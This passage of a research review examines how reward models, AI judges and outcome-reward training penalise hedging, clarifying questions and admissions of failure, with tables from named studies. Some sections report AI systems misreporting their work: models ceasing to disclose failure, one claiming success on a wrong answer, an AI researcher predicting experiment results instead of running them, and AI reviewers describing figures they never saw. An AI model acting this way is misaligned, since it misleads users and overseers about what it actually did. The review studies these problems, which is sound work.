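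One of the models Leng and colleagues tested, Tulu 2, was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. The calculation above uses the same relation, with τ as the constant, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the bias.

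### Two corrections for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues devised two corrections, both for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. One of them, PPO-M, changes the reward model. For each pair of answers in the preference data, it makes copies with high and low stated confidence and continues training the reward model to minimise

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

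Here R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The first term rewards high confidence in the answer raters chose, and the second rewards low confidence in the one they rejected. The method needs no answer key, but it uses the raters' choice as a proxy for correctness. If the raters chose a fluent wrong answer, the reward model learns to reward high confidence in it.

The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

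reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

In this formula, r̂ is the score of the bare answer, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1 and an answer scores 2. Stating a confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 2.8, while stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. If the answer scores 0 instead, stating 0.9 lowers its reward to −0.8, and stating 0.1 raises it to 0.8.

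The formula simplifies to Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so the stated confidence works like the size of a bet. An answer with zero stated confidence earns the average reward, however bad it is. This protects honest admissions of a poor answer, but the best policy is to state either full or zero confidence. A model that expects its answer to score above average does best by stating full confidence, even if it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The average also mixes scores from different prompts, and a reward model trained only on comparisons within a prompt may not put those scores on the same scale.

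The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that the model stated more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

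| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence and the original reward model | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The third row shows the biased reward model's effect most clearly. When the model had to give confidence scores during training and the original reward model judged them, the scores became almost useless as a guide to correctness. Both corrections recovered some of that information and lowered the calibration error. But neither made confidence more informative than it was before RLHF, so much of the improvement probably came from the model lowering its confidence on all answers.

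Results were similar across the other datasets and on Mistral 7B, with a few exceptions. The corrections had little effect on general chat quality. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. The confidence results cover only numerical scores on questions with known answers. A model could learn to give sensible confidence scores while avoiding replies such as "the evidence does not settle this".

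### Five reward models compared

Fein and colleagues tested hedged wording on complete answers, using five reward models. Three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI were at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had studied. They took questions from four benchmarks, including school mathematics and graduate-level knowledge, and compared the scores each model gave to "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", for both correct and incorrect answers.

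An ideal ranking puts hedged answers between plain correct and plain wrong ones. The reward models mostly put plain correct answers first, but they ranked hedged answers too low. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was plain than when it was hedged. The last two columns below show averages across the four benchmarks, and an ideal reward model would score 100% in both.

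| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |

The OpenAssistant model picked the correct answer only about half the time even when neither answer was hedged. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small penalty is not evidence of quality.

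The size of the bias also depends on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the leaderboard, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one 67% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, but only 27% of the time on school mathematics. The Allen Institute's model scored most hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones on PlausibleQA, but almost none on mathematics.

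These scores strongly favour guessing. When a policy is uncertain about an answer to a mathematics problem, hedging will usually lower its reward whether the answer is right or wrong. In the comparison with Skywork-Llama-8B, a policy would score higher on most problems by stating a wrong answer plainly than by hedging a right one.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also devised a repair that does not retrain the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues averaged these activations over hedged answers and over plain answers, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. The result is a direction, p, that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, of every answer:

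h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The term p · h measures how strongly the answer points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. The repair for hedging used α = 1, which removes all of it. If the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, the repair subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from the score.

Fein and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and 1,172 from the fourth to find the direction, then tested the repair on separate questions. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Hedged wrong answers had rarely outscored plain wrong ones, but after the repair they did so 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

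Results on RewardBench2 also help test whether the direction captures more than one stock phrase. The repair changed which answer won in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, and the new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be chance.

After the repair, the reward models also became more selective about when they scored hedged answers higher. If a model could pick the correct answer to a question when the answers had no hedges, it still tended to score the plain version of that answer higher, but on questions it got wrong, it usually scored the hedged version higher. These scores depend on the reward model's accuracy, not the policy's, so a policy that can answer a question correctly would still get a higher reward for hedging if the reward model gets that question wrong.

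The repair makes a reward model roughly neutral about hedges, but it does not teach the model to reward hedging when the answer is wrong. Rewarding those hedges would push the last column of the table towards 100%. Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose between low, medium and high stated confidence for each answer, and measured how well those choices tracked the models' own accuracy. The correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even α = 1 reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13.

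Developers who use the repair may also have to adjust τ, because it narrows the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, and a smaller gap with the same τ means weaker pressure towards good answers. On RewardBench2, the average gap fell from 10.7 to 7.6 in Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 20.2 to 5.2 in another Skywork model. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired scores or use them to choose among many sampled answers. They did use a similar repair for length to choose among sampled answers, and it slightly improved accuracy on mathematics.

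The questions in these tests also all had known answers, so a hedge was never the best possible reply. For a research question, the best reply may be that the evidence is inconclusive. The tests provide even less evidence about how reward models score null results, which need no hedge. A reward model could score them low for reasons unrelated to the hedging direction.

### AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges change an AI judge's verdict. In one part, the judge uses a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer to a question is correct. In the other, it picks the correct answer from a pair, with no reference answer. GPT-4o added common hedges or emphatic phrases to the answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

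The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4, and how often they picked the correct answer from a pair.

| AI judge | Accepts a plain correct answer | Accepts a hedged correct answer | Picks the correct answer, neither hedged | Picks the correct answer when only it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
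| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Stronger judges generally handled hedged answers better, but GPT-4o rejected many that matched the reference. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Some of GPT-4o's rejections may be defensible, because a strict marker might read a hedge such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as declining to commit. That can't explain the whole pattern, since an answer still followed the hedge.

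GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, and its accuracy on wrong answers from GPT-4 rose from 82.1% to 88.6%. It judged hedged answers more strictly in general but did not get better at telling right from wrong. Emphatic phrases had a much smaller effect and usually lowered an answer's chances slightly, as they did with Zhou and colleagues' annotators.

The bias matters more when correctness does not decide the comparison. In another test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither might be correct. It chose the stronger model's answer 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, that rate fell to 22.8%. This is a shift of about 1.6 on the Bradley–Terry scale, roughly eight times the gap in the 55 to 45 example. A developer who used such a judge to label training data would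 teach the policy to drop its hedges.

### Why the human judges in EMBER ignored hedges

Nine people also marked EMBER answers, with three assigned to each version of 100 items. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on emphatic ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. These results can be consistent with the studies in which raters marked down cautious answers, because the tasks were different. The people in EMBER only had to decide whether the model's answer matched a reference answer. Preference raters usually have no reference and decide which answer is better, so they can mark an answer down for hedging even when they believe it is correct.

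The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had to find factual errors themselves, and they judged cautious answers too harshly relative to assertive ones. Hedging seems to affect people's judgment of accuracy mainly when they cannot easily check the facts.

The human sample was small. If we treat the 300 judgments of each version as independent, the true effect of hedging on human accuracy could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 5. The contrast with GPT-4o is still clear, because its accuracy across the whole question-answering part of EMBER fell by about 10 points when the answers were hedged. The AI judges had the same reference answers as the people, so a lack of information does not explain their errors.

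### Newer judges

EMBER tested judge models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) still cites EMBER for the finding that AI judges penalise uncertainty. The newer tests broaden the evidence without directly repeating EMBER's comparison.

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI judges scored answers in job interviews. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every judge scored the hedged answers lower. Three attempts to remove the bias reduced the average gap, but in some judges the bias stayed the same or got worse. An employer might reasonably want decisive candidates, so this penalty is less clearly an error than a wrong verdict on a factual answer.

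Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias. Some of the judges write out a verdict, and others only give a score. The benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes answers from human preference data and adds one irrelevant feature to an answer, such as a fake citation or a confident tone. It counts only cases that the judge got right before the change, which separates bias from ordinary mistakes. The judges showed substantial biases of several kinds.

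To reduce these biases, the researchers trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had the misleading feature, and this worked with little loss of general ability. However, their example for confidence compares a plain correct answer with a wrong one that begins "Undoubtedly". A judge could learn to ignore such emphasis and still mark down a correct answer that begins "I'm not sure, but".

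Letting judges reason before they decide may also help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning raised the consistency of verdicts from 83–91% to 91–94% across most of the biases it examined. The biases it examined included the order of the answers and claims about what most people think, but not hedging, so the improvement might not extend to hedged answers.

### AI reviewers and null findings

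AI reviewers of scientific papers are the closest parallel to the economists who rated null results as less publishable. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that these reviewers inherit from their training data. The claim is plausible, since published papers contain too few null results, but measuring the preference would require showing a reviewer two versions of a paper that differ only in the finding.

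Experiments on AI reviewers have more often varied other features. *Prestige over merit* (2025) looked at how the author's identity affected the reviews. In a bachelor's thesis, *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) changed the numbers in abstracts and had GPT-4o-mini score them out of 100. Removing numbers lowered the score by 1.97 points on average, and adding plausible ones to abstracts that lacked them raised it by 1.64. The effects are small, but they suggest that a null result might score slightly higher if reported with its margin, as in "any slowdown is below 1%".

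*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with 100 papers by people and a matching set by an AI system. The AI reviewer kept giving low scores to some human papers that discussed risks or unfairness, even after several revisions, although human reviewers considered those papers valuable. This bias is easy to mistake for a penalty on null results, but a paper can report a positive finding in critical terms, for example by showing that a hiring model discriminates against women. A null result can also be good news, as when a careful test finds no such discrimination. An aversion to criticism could therefore help some null results and hurt others.

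The same simulation shows that an AI reviewer may learn little about whether a study was sound. To save time, the AI system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. Its papers still beat human papers on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and lost in 26%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. A reviewer with these weaknesses cannot reliably tell whether a null result came from a careful test or from one too weak to find anything, even if it has no general bias against null results.

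*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes, as future work, an experiment that could help explain such weaknesses. It would compare AI reviews written with and without examples of failed research in the prompt, to test whether the examples help AI reviewers find flaws.

Even a judge that can check the evidence could penalise a correct answer that contradicts its expectations. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested judges that could inspect the results of an AI agent's work. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived. When the prompt also contained a false warning from a supposed expert, the judge still confirmed the rows but lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work. A judge that expects a program to contain a bug could similarly penalise a correct report of no bug.

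## Ambiguous questions and disagreement among raters

Raters who judge well can still disagree about an ambiguous question, because each may correctly prefer the answer that fits their own reading. Ordinary preference training then favours the more popular reading. Researchers have tried reward models that allow ties or predict disagreement, and labels that score a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. Each method recovers some of the information that ordinary training loses, but the reward models detect disagreement poorly, and the evidence for the new labels comes from simulated users.

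### How a split becomes a winner

Suppose 60% of the people who ask a question mean one thing and 40% mean another. A model writes an answer for each reading, and each rater chooses the answer that fits their own reading. If the developer trains on every rater's choice, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the popular answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the less popular one under 2% of the time.

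If five people rate each pair and the majority decides, the popular reading wins 68% of the time and its lead grows to 0.77. The less popular answer then appears in about one in 2,000 replies.

When a question can be read in two ways, raters may prefer an answer to either reading over a reply that asks which one the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often guess. Raters usually see only the next reply, so they compare a complete answer based on a guess with a clarifying question that has not yet led to an answer.

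The Bradley–Terry formula also has no outcome for "both are fair readings". Some datasets let raters declare a tie, but developers then have to fit it into a model of wins and losses. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of responses that were similar in quality, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Chatbot rankings have counted a tie as half a win, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

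Other datasets simply name a winner. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) reproduce two answers from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, about the dancer Ninette de Valois. GPT-4 gave both answers 8.5, but the version of the dataset prepared for training lists the one ending with "Confidence: 95%" as the winner. Training on this pair rewards a statement of confidence that made no difference to the score.

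### How often raters disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this measure, raters disagreed on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

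The researchers sorted a small sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The request was underspecified in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. If the sample is representative, ambiguous requests contribute to disagreement on roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Length was a more common cause of the sampled disagreements (38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2), and errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

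Standard reward models do not reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, one on majority verdicts and one on every rater's choice. The table shows the average win probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on every choice |
|---|---|---|
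| No rater opposes the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Raters disagree | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Some raters strongly prefer each answer | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The model trained on majority verdicts was as decisive about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Even on tied pairs, its preferred response led by about 0.7, more than the 0.41 in the example above. Training on every choice made the model less decisive in general, but it still treated disputed and agreed pairs alike.

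### Predicting the spread of opinion

When two answers have equal scores, raters may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, so Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a normal distribution for each answer. The mean represents the answer's typical rating, and the variance represents how much raters differ. If the two answers' rewards differ by less than 0.5, the expected label is a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference.

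Suppose the difference averages zero. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will declare a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the answers. Training fits these predictions to the proportion of raters who gave each label. The researchers flag a pair as a likely dispute if the difference in means is small and the spread is large.

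They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the method gives a random disputed pair a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.615 for the new model, which picked the raters' preferred answer just as often. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the proportion of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 did better at finding disputes (0.648) but slightly worse at picking the preferred answer (65.9% against 68.3%).

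An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. It may be enough to choose which pairs people should check, but not to decide individual cases. Most disputes also involve style, so a flagged pair does not necessarily come from an ambiguous request. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing flagged pairs or treating them separately in training, but they did not train a policy that way.

Developers who already have several votes on each pair can treat agreement among raters as a sign of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) did this with MultiPref. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

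### Reward models that allow ties

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry formula to include ties. They reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. Their formula adds a parameter ν, which is at least 1:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + ν e^(r_B))

Swapping the scores gives the chance that B beats A, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues use ν = 3, which makes equally good answers tie half the time.

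| A's lead in score | A wins under Bradley–Terry | A wins, ν = 3 | Tie, ν = 3 | B wins, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 1% |

Roger Davidson's 1970 version makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both versions, training on a pair labelled as a tie moves the two scores closer together.

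Forcing raters to choose does not by itself make a reward model too decisive. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that if raters break ties at random, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model underestimates the differences between answers. In the table, an answer with a true lead of 1 would win 68% of forced choices, from which the ordinary model would estimate a lead of 0.77.

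The greater danger is that raters break ties in a consistent direction. Suppose a direct answer and a clarifying question are equally good. Half the raters see a tie, and 70% of them pick the direct answer when forced to choose. The other half split evenly, so the direct answer wins 60% of the time. The reward model gives it the same lead of 0.41 as in the earlier example, although the raters as a group have no real preference for it.

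A tie option would not capture every ambiguous question. A rater who reads "the Giants" as the San Francisco team will strongly prefer the San Francisco roster, and a rater who thinks of New York will strongly prefer the New York one. Neither has reason to choose a tie unless the instructions ask them to consider what other users might mean.

### What tie-aware training has achieved

Chen and colleagues built both tie formulas into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO produced worse results when they added tied pairs to its training data. The tie-aware versions kept their quality and stayed closer to the starting model. On new pairs of translations, a classifier based on ordinary DPO identified 33% of the ties, while one based on the Rao–Kupper version identified 72%. Overall accuracy at separating ties from clear preferences was 60% for the ordinary DPO classifier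 and 73% for the Rao–Kupper one.

Guo and colleagues report that their tie-aware version of DPO also modelled preferences better than ordinary DPO when trained on datasets with up to 30% ties. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage. Chen and colleagues identified ties from automatic scores, Guo and colleagues from equal GPT-4 ratings, and Liu and colleagues from labels by open language models, so none of the ties were labelled by people. The results show that the formulas can use tie labels, but they don't show that the formulas help models with ambiguous requests.

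A tie-aware formula also cannot correct a judge that rewards decisiveness. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma and judged every pair itself, in both orders. The researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, then used the Rao–Kupper formula to turn the results into rewards.

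The model still became more decisive. On everyday requests for advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring, and a larger judge also found a drop, though a smaller one. Accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Training had rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured. The judge rarely declared a tie outright (3.6% of pairs in a separate test before training), so most ties came from inconsistent verdicts. The experiment does not show whether the tie formula reduced the shift, because it had no comparison run with ordinary Bradley–Terry scoring and the researchers had chosen dilemmas that allow no compromise.

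Developers can also create ties to counter a known bias. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take the preferred answer from a pair and change only an irrelevant feature, such as its length. They then train the model on the two versions as a tie, with each equally likely to be labelled the winner. A tie changes nothing if the model already scores both versions equally, so they select the ties with the largest score gaps or the largest predicted effect. Selecting ties this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. Developers could try the same with clarifying questions and direct answers, but they would first need to know which pairs are equally good.

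RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. These prompts are clear, and any right answer satisfies every user, but an ambiguous request is harder because an answer that satisfies one user is wrong for another.

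### Judging a question by what follows

AI judges tend to mark clarifying questions down. Zhang and colleagues looked at acceptable replies to underspecified prompts and found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. The two groups did not necessarily answer the same prompts, which may explain part of the gap. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the researchers found six ambiguous cases in which one model asked a question, and the model that asked lost five of them. In one example, a user wanted three Spanish translations of an obscure slang phrase. A model that guessed the meaning scored 8, and one that asked for it scored 2.

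To give such questions a fair chance, Zhang, Knox and Choi label replies by how the conversation turns out. They start with a question for which several people have given different correct answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants. The procedure for a clarifying question is as follows:

1. The model asks its question.
2. Each simulated user replies according to the answer they want.
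3. The model answers each user separately.
4. The question's score is the share of users who receive the answer they wanted.

A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer. If three users ask for the Giants' roster and each means a different team, a direct answer can score at most 1/3, while asking "Which Giants?" can score 1. When the scores are equal, the method labels the direct answer as preferred, which discourages questions that help nobody. The researchers used these labels to train models with DPO.

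The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on factual questions. F1 combines the share of the wanted answers that the model gave with the share of its answers that were right, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Model turns per question | F1, clear questions | F1, ambiguous questions | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
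| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on future-turn labels | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on future-turn labels | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The model learned to ask better questions when trained with future-turn labels, while the ordinary reward model gave no overall benefit here. Future-turn labels also worked better for two other base models, although the ordinary reward model did help Llama 2.

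The gain on clear questions is suspicious, because a question with one correct answer should need no clarification. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that asking for clarification can help a model find correct answers in general. But their simulated users know the answer they want. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies can still give strong hints. Real users who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints, so the figures probably overstate how much asking would help them.

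### When asking costs more than guessing

Every clarifying question makes the user read and reply before getting an answer. In this test, 788 of the 1,960 questions had only one answer, so a model that always asked for clarification would have needlessly delayed the users who asked them. Long lists of possible interpretations also take time to read, and the raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 often disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

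The models that could choose were poor at telling when to ask. With Llama 2, the choice to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking. About 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, so always asking would have matched the labels more often. F1 was slightly higher with the model's choices (24.3) than with random ones (23.4). Answering an ambiguous question directly may also be reasonable if the model can't use the user's clarification to find the right answer.

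But selective asking compared poorly with a random mix of the specialised systems. Sending a random 57% of questions to the Llama 3 system that always asks, and the rest to the one that always answers, should give an F1 of about 31.5 for the same number of turns, while the model that chose when to ask scored 29.1. The same calculation favours random mixing for the other two base models, perhaps because learning both tasks made the combined model worse at each.

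The comparison also understates the value of direct answers, because a simulated user who gets the wrong reading cannot correct the model. Suppose 90% of people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York. If the model states that assumption and answers, only one user in ten needs another exchange, whereas a clarifying question adds one for every user. Even with three equally likely Giants teams, guessing adds an average of only two-thirds of an exchange. Guessing therefore always adds fewer exchanges on average, provided users notice a wrong guess and can easily correct it. Asking makes more sense when users might miss the mistake, or when the model is about to do something hard to undo, such as deleting files.

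Future-turn labels could take this into account by letting users correct a wrong guess and subtracting a penalty for each extra turn. Even a fixed penalty would help. If a clarifying question always led to the right answer but carried a penalty of 0.2, it would score 0.8, which is higher than the 1/3 for guessing a Giants team but lower than the 0.9 for assuming Rochester, New York. Without the penalty, asking would score higher in both cases. The right penalty depends on how much users mind the delay, which the number of turns in a simulated conversation does not measure.

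## What happens to admissions of failure when only success is rewarded

Models trained on outcome rewards can stop admitting failure, even though the rewards come from a checker and not from a rater or reward model that might mark such admissions down. Sometimes honesty lowers the model's reward. In other cases, a failed answer gets the same reward whatever it says, so the model's reporting habits depend largely on chance.

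### Penalty and neglect

An outcome reward can penalise honesty, depending on when the model gives up. A model that replies "I don't know" instead of attempting a problem scores 0, whereas a guess might score 1, so training favours guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on solvable competition problems. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases, and after training none of the models refused more than 8% of unanswerable mathematics problems.

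The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Three of the models now refused 73% to 90% of unanswerable mathematics problems. The fourth refused at most 4%, perhaps because it gave that reply too rarely for training to reinforce it. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on one set of competition problems and by no more than 5 on the other tests.

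A failed attempt scores 0 whether or not the model admits the failure at the end, so this reward neither encourages nor penalises honesty. Other reward schemes directly reward false claims. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model could earn a guaranteed reward by calling a buggy program correct.

On long tasks, training can penalise admissions of failure as well as fail to reward them, because an agent that stops to report that it is stuck gives up any chance of succeeding later. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative forum post, argues that training never reinforces such reports if the environment has no simulated user to receive them. If environments reward these reports only on short tasks, a model may learn never to give up on long ones. The post acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of how well companies simulate users.

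### Twenty runs of the same training

Feng and colleagues studied neglect on its own, mainly with Countdown puzzles. A puzzle might ask for 10 from the numbers 3, 5, 18 and 19, which 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)) solves. In one failed answer they print, a model tries several combinations and then reports, "No exact solution turned up in this search." This is honest and doesn't claim that the puzzle is impossible. In another, a model gives a wrong expression without comment. In a third, a model works out that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10, announces success and submits 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15.

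In the main experiments, the researchers first taught the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to report failure by fine-tuning it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches. To make each failed search, they gave a model a puzzle with an unreachable target, stopped it after at least eight attempts and added a short, accurate report of the failure. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the randomness in the model's answers.

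After each run, the model answered 20 test puzzles 24 times each. The disclosure rate was the share of failed answers that admitted failure. A program detected these admissions by searching for phrases such as "unable to find", and a human reader agreed with the program on 80 of 97 answers.

The 20 models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles, but their disclosure rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The researchers had picked test puzzles on which the starting model failed and reported the failure. This choice does not explain the spread, because disclosure also ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 other puzzles.

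The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a developer who chose the model that solved the most puzzles would be choosing its honesty about failure more or less at random.

| Training step | Average disclosure | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | – |
| 15 | 69.1% | 6.1 |
| 60 | 70.8% | 9.5 |
| 150 | 66.6% | 13.9 |
| 300 | 62.8% | 18.5 |

The average fell only slightly, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below it. If we treat the starting level as exact, the true average change could be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4. A model's rank at step 150 was a poor guide to its rank at step 300 (correlation 0.14), so the runs were not simply losing the habit of admitting failure at different speeds. The main result is therefore that the habit was unstable, with no clear sign of a steady decline over these 300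 steps.

Disclosure may still erode later in training. Feng and colleagues continued three runs of the 1.5B model to step 600, where disclosure rates were 3.9%, 0% and 0%. A broader detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures, so part of the drop was a change of wording. Three runs are too few to establish a trend.

### Other models and tasks

The instability also appeared in other models and on a second task, which asks for the shortest path through a grid.

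| Setting | Runs | Disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
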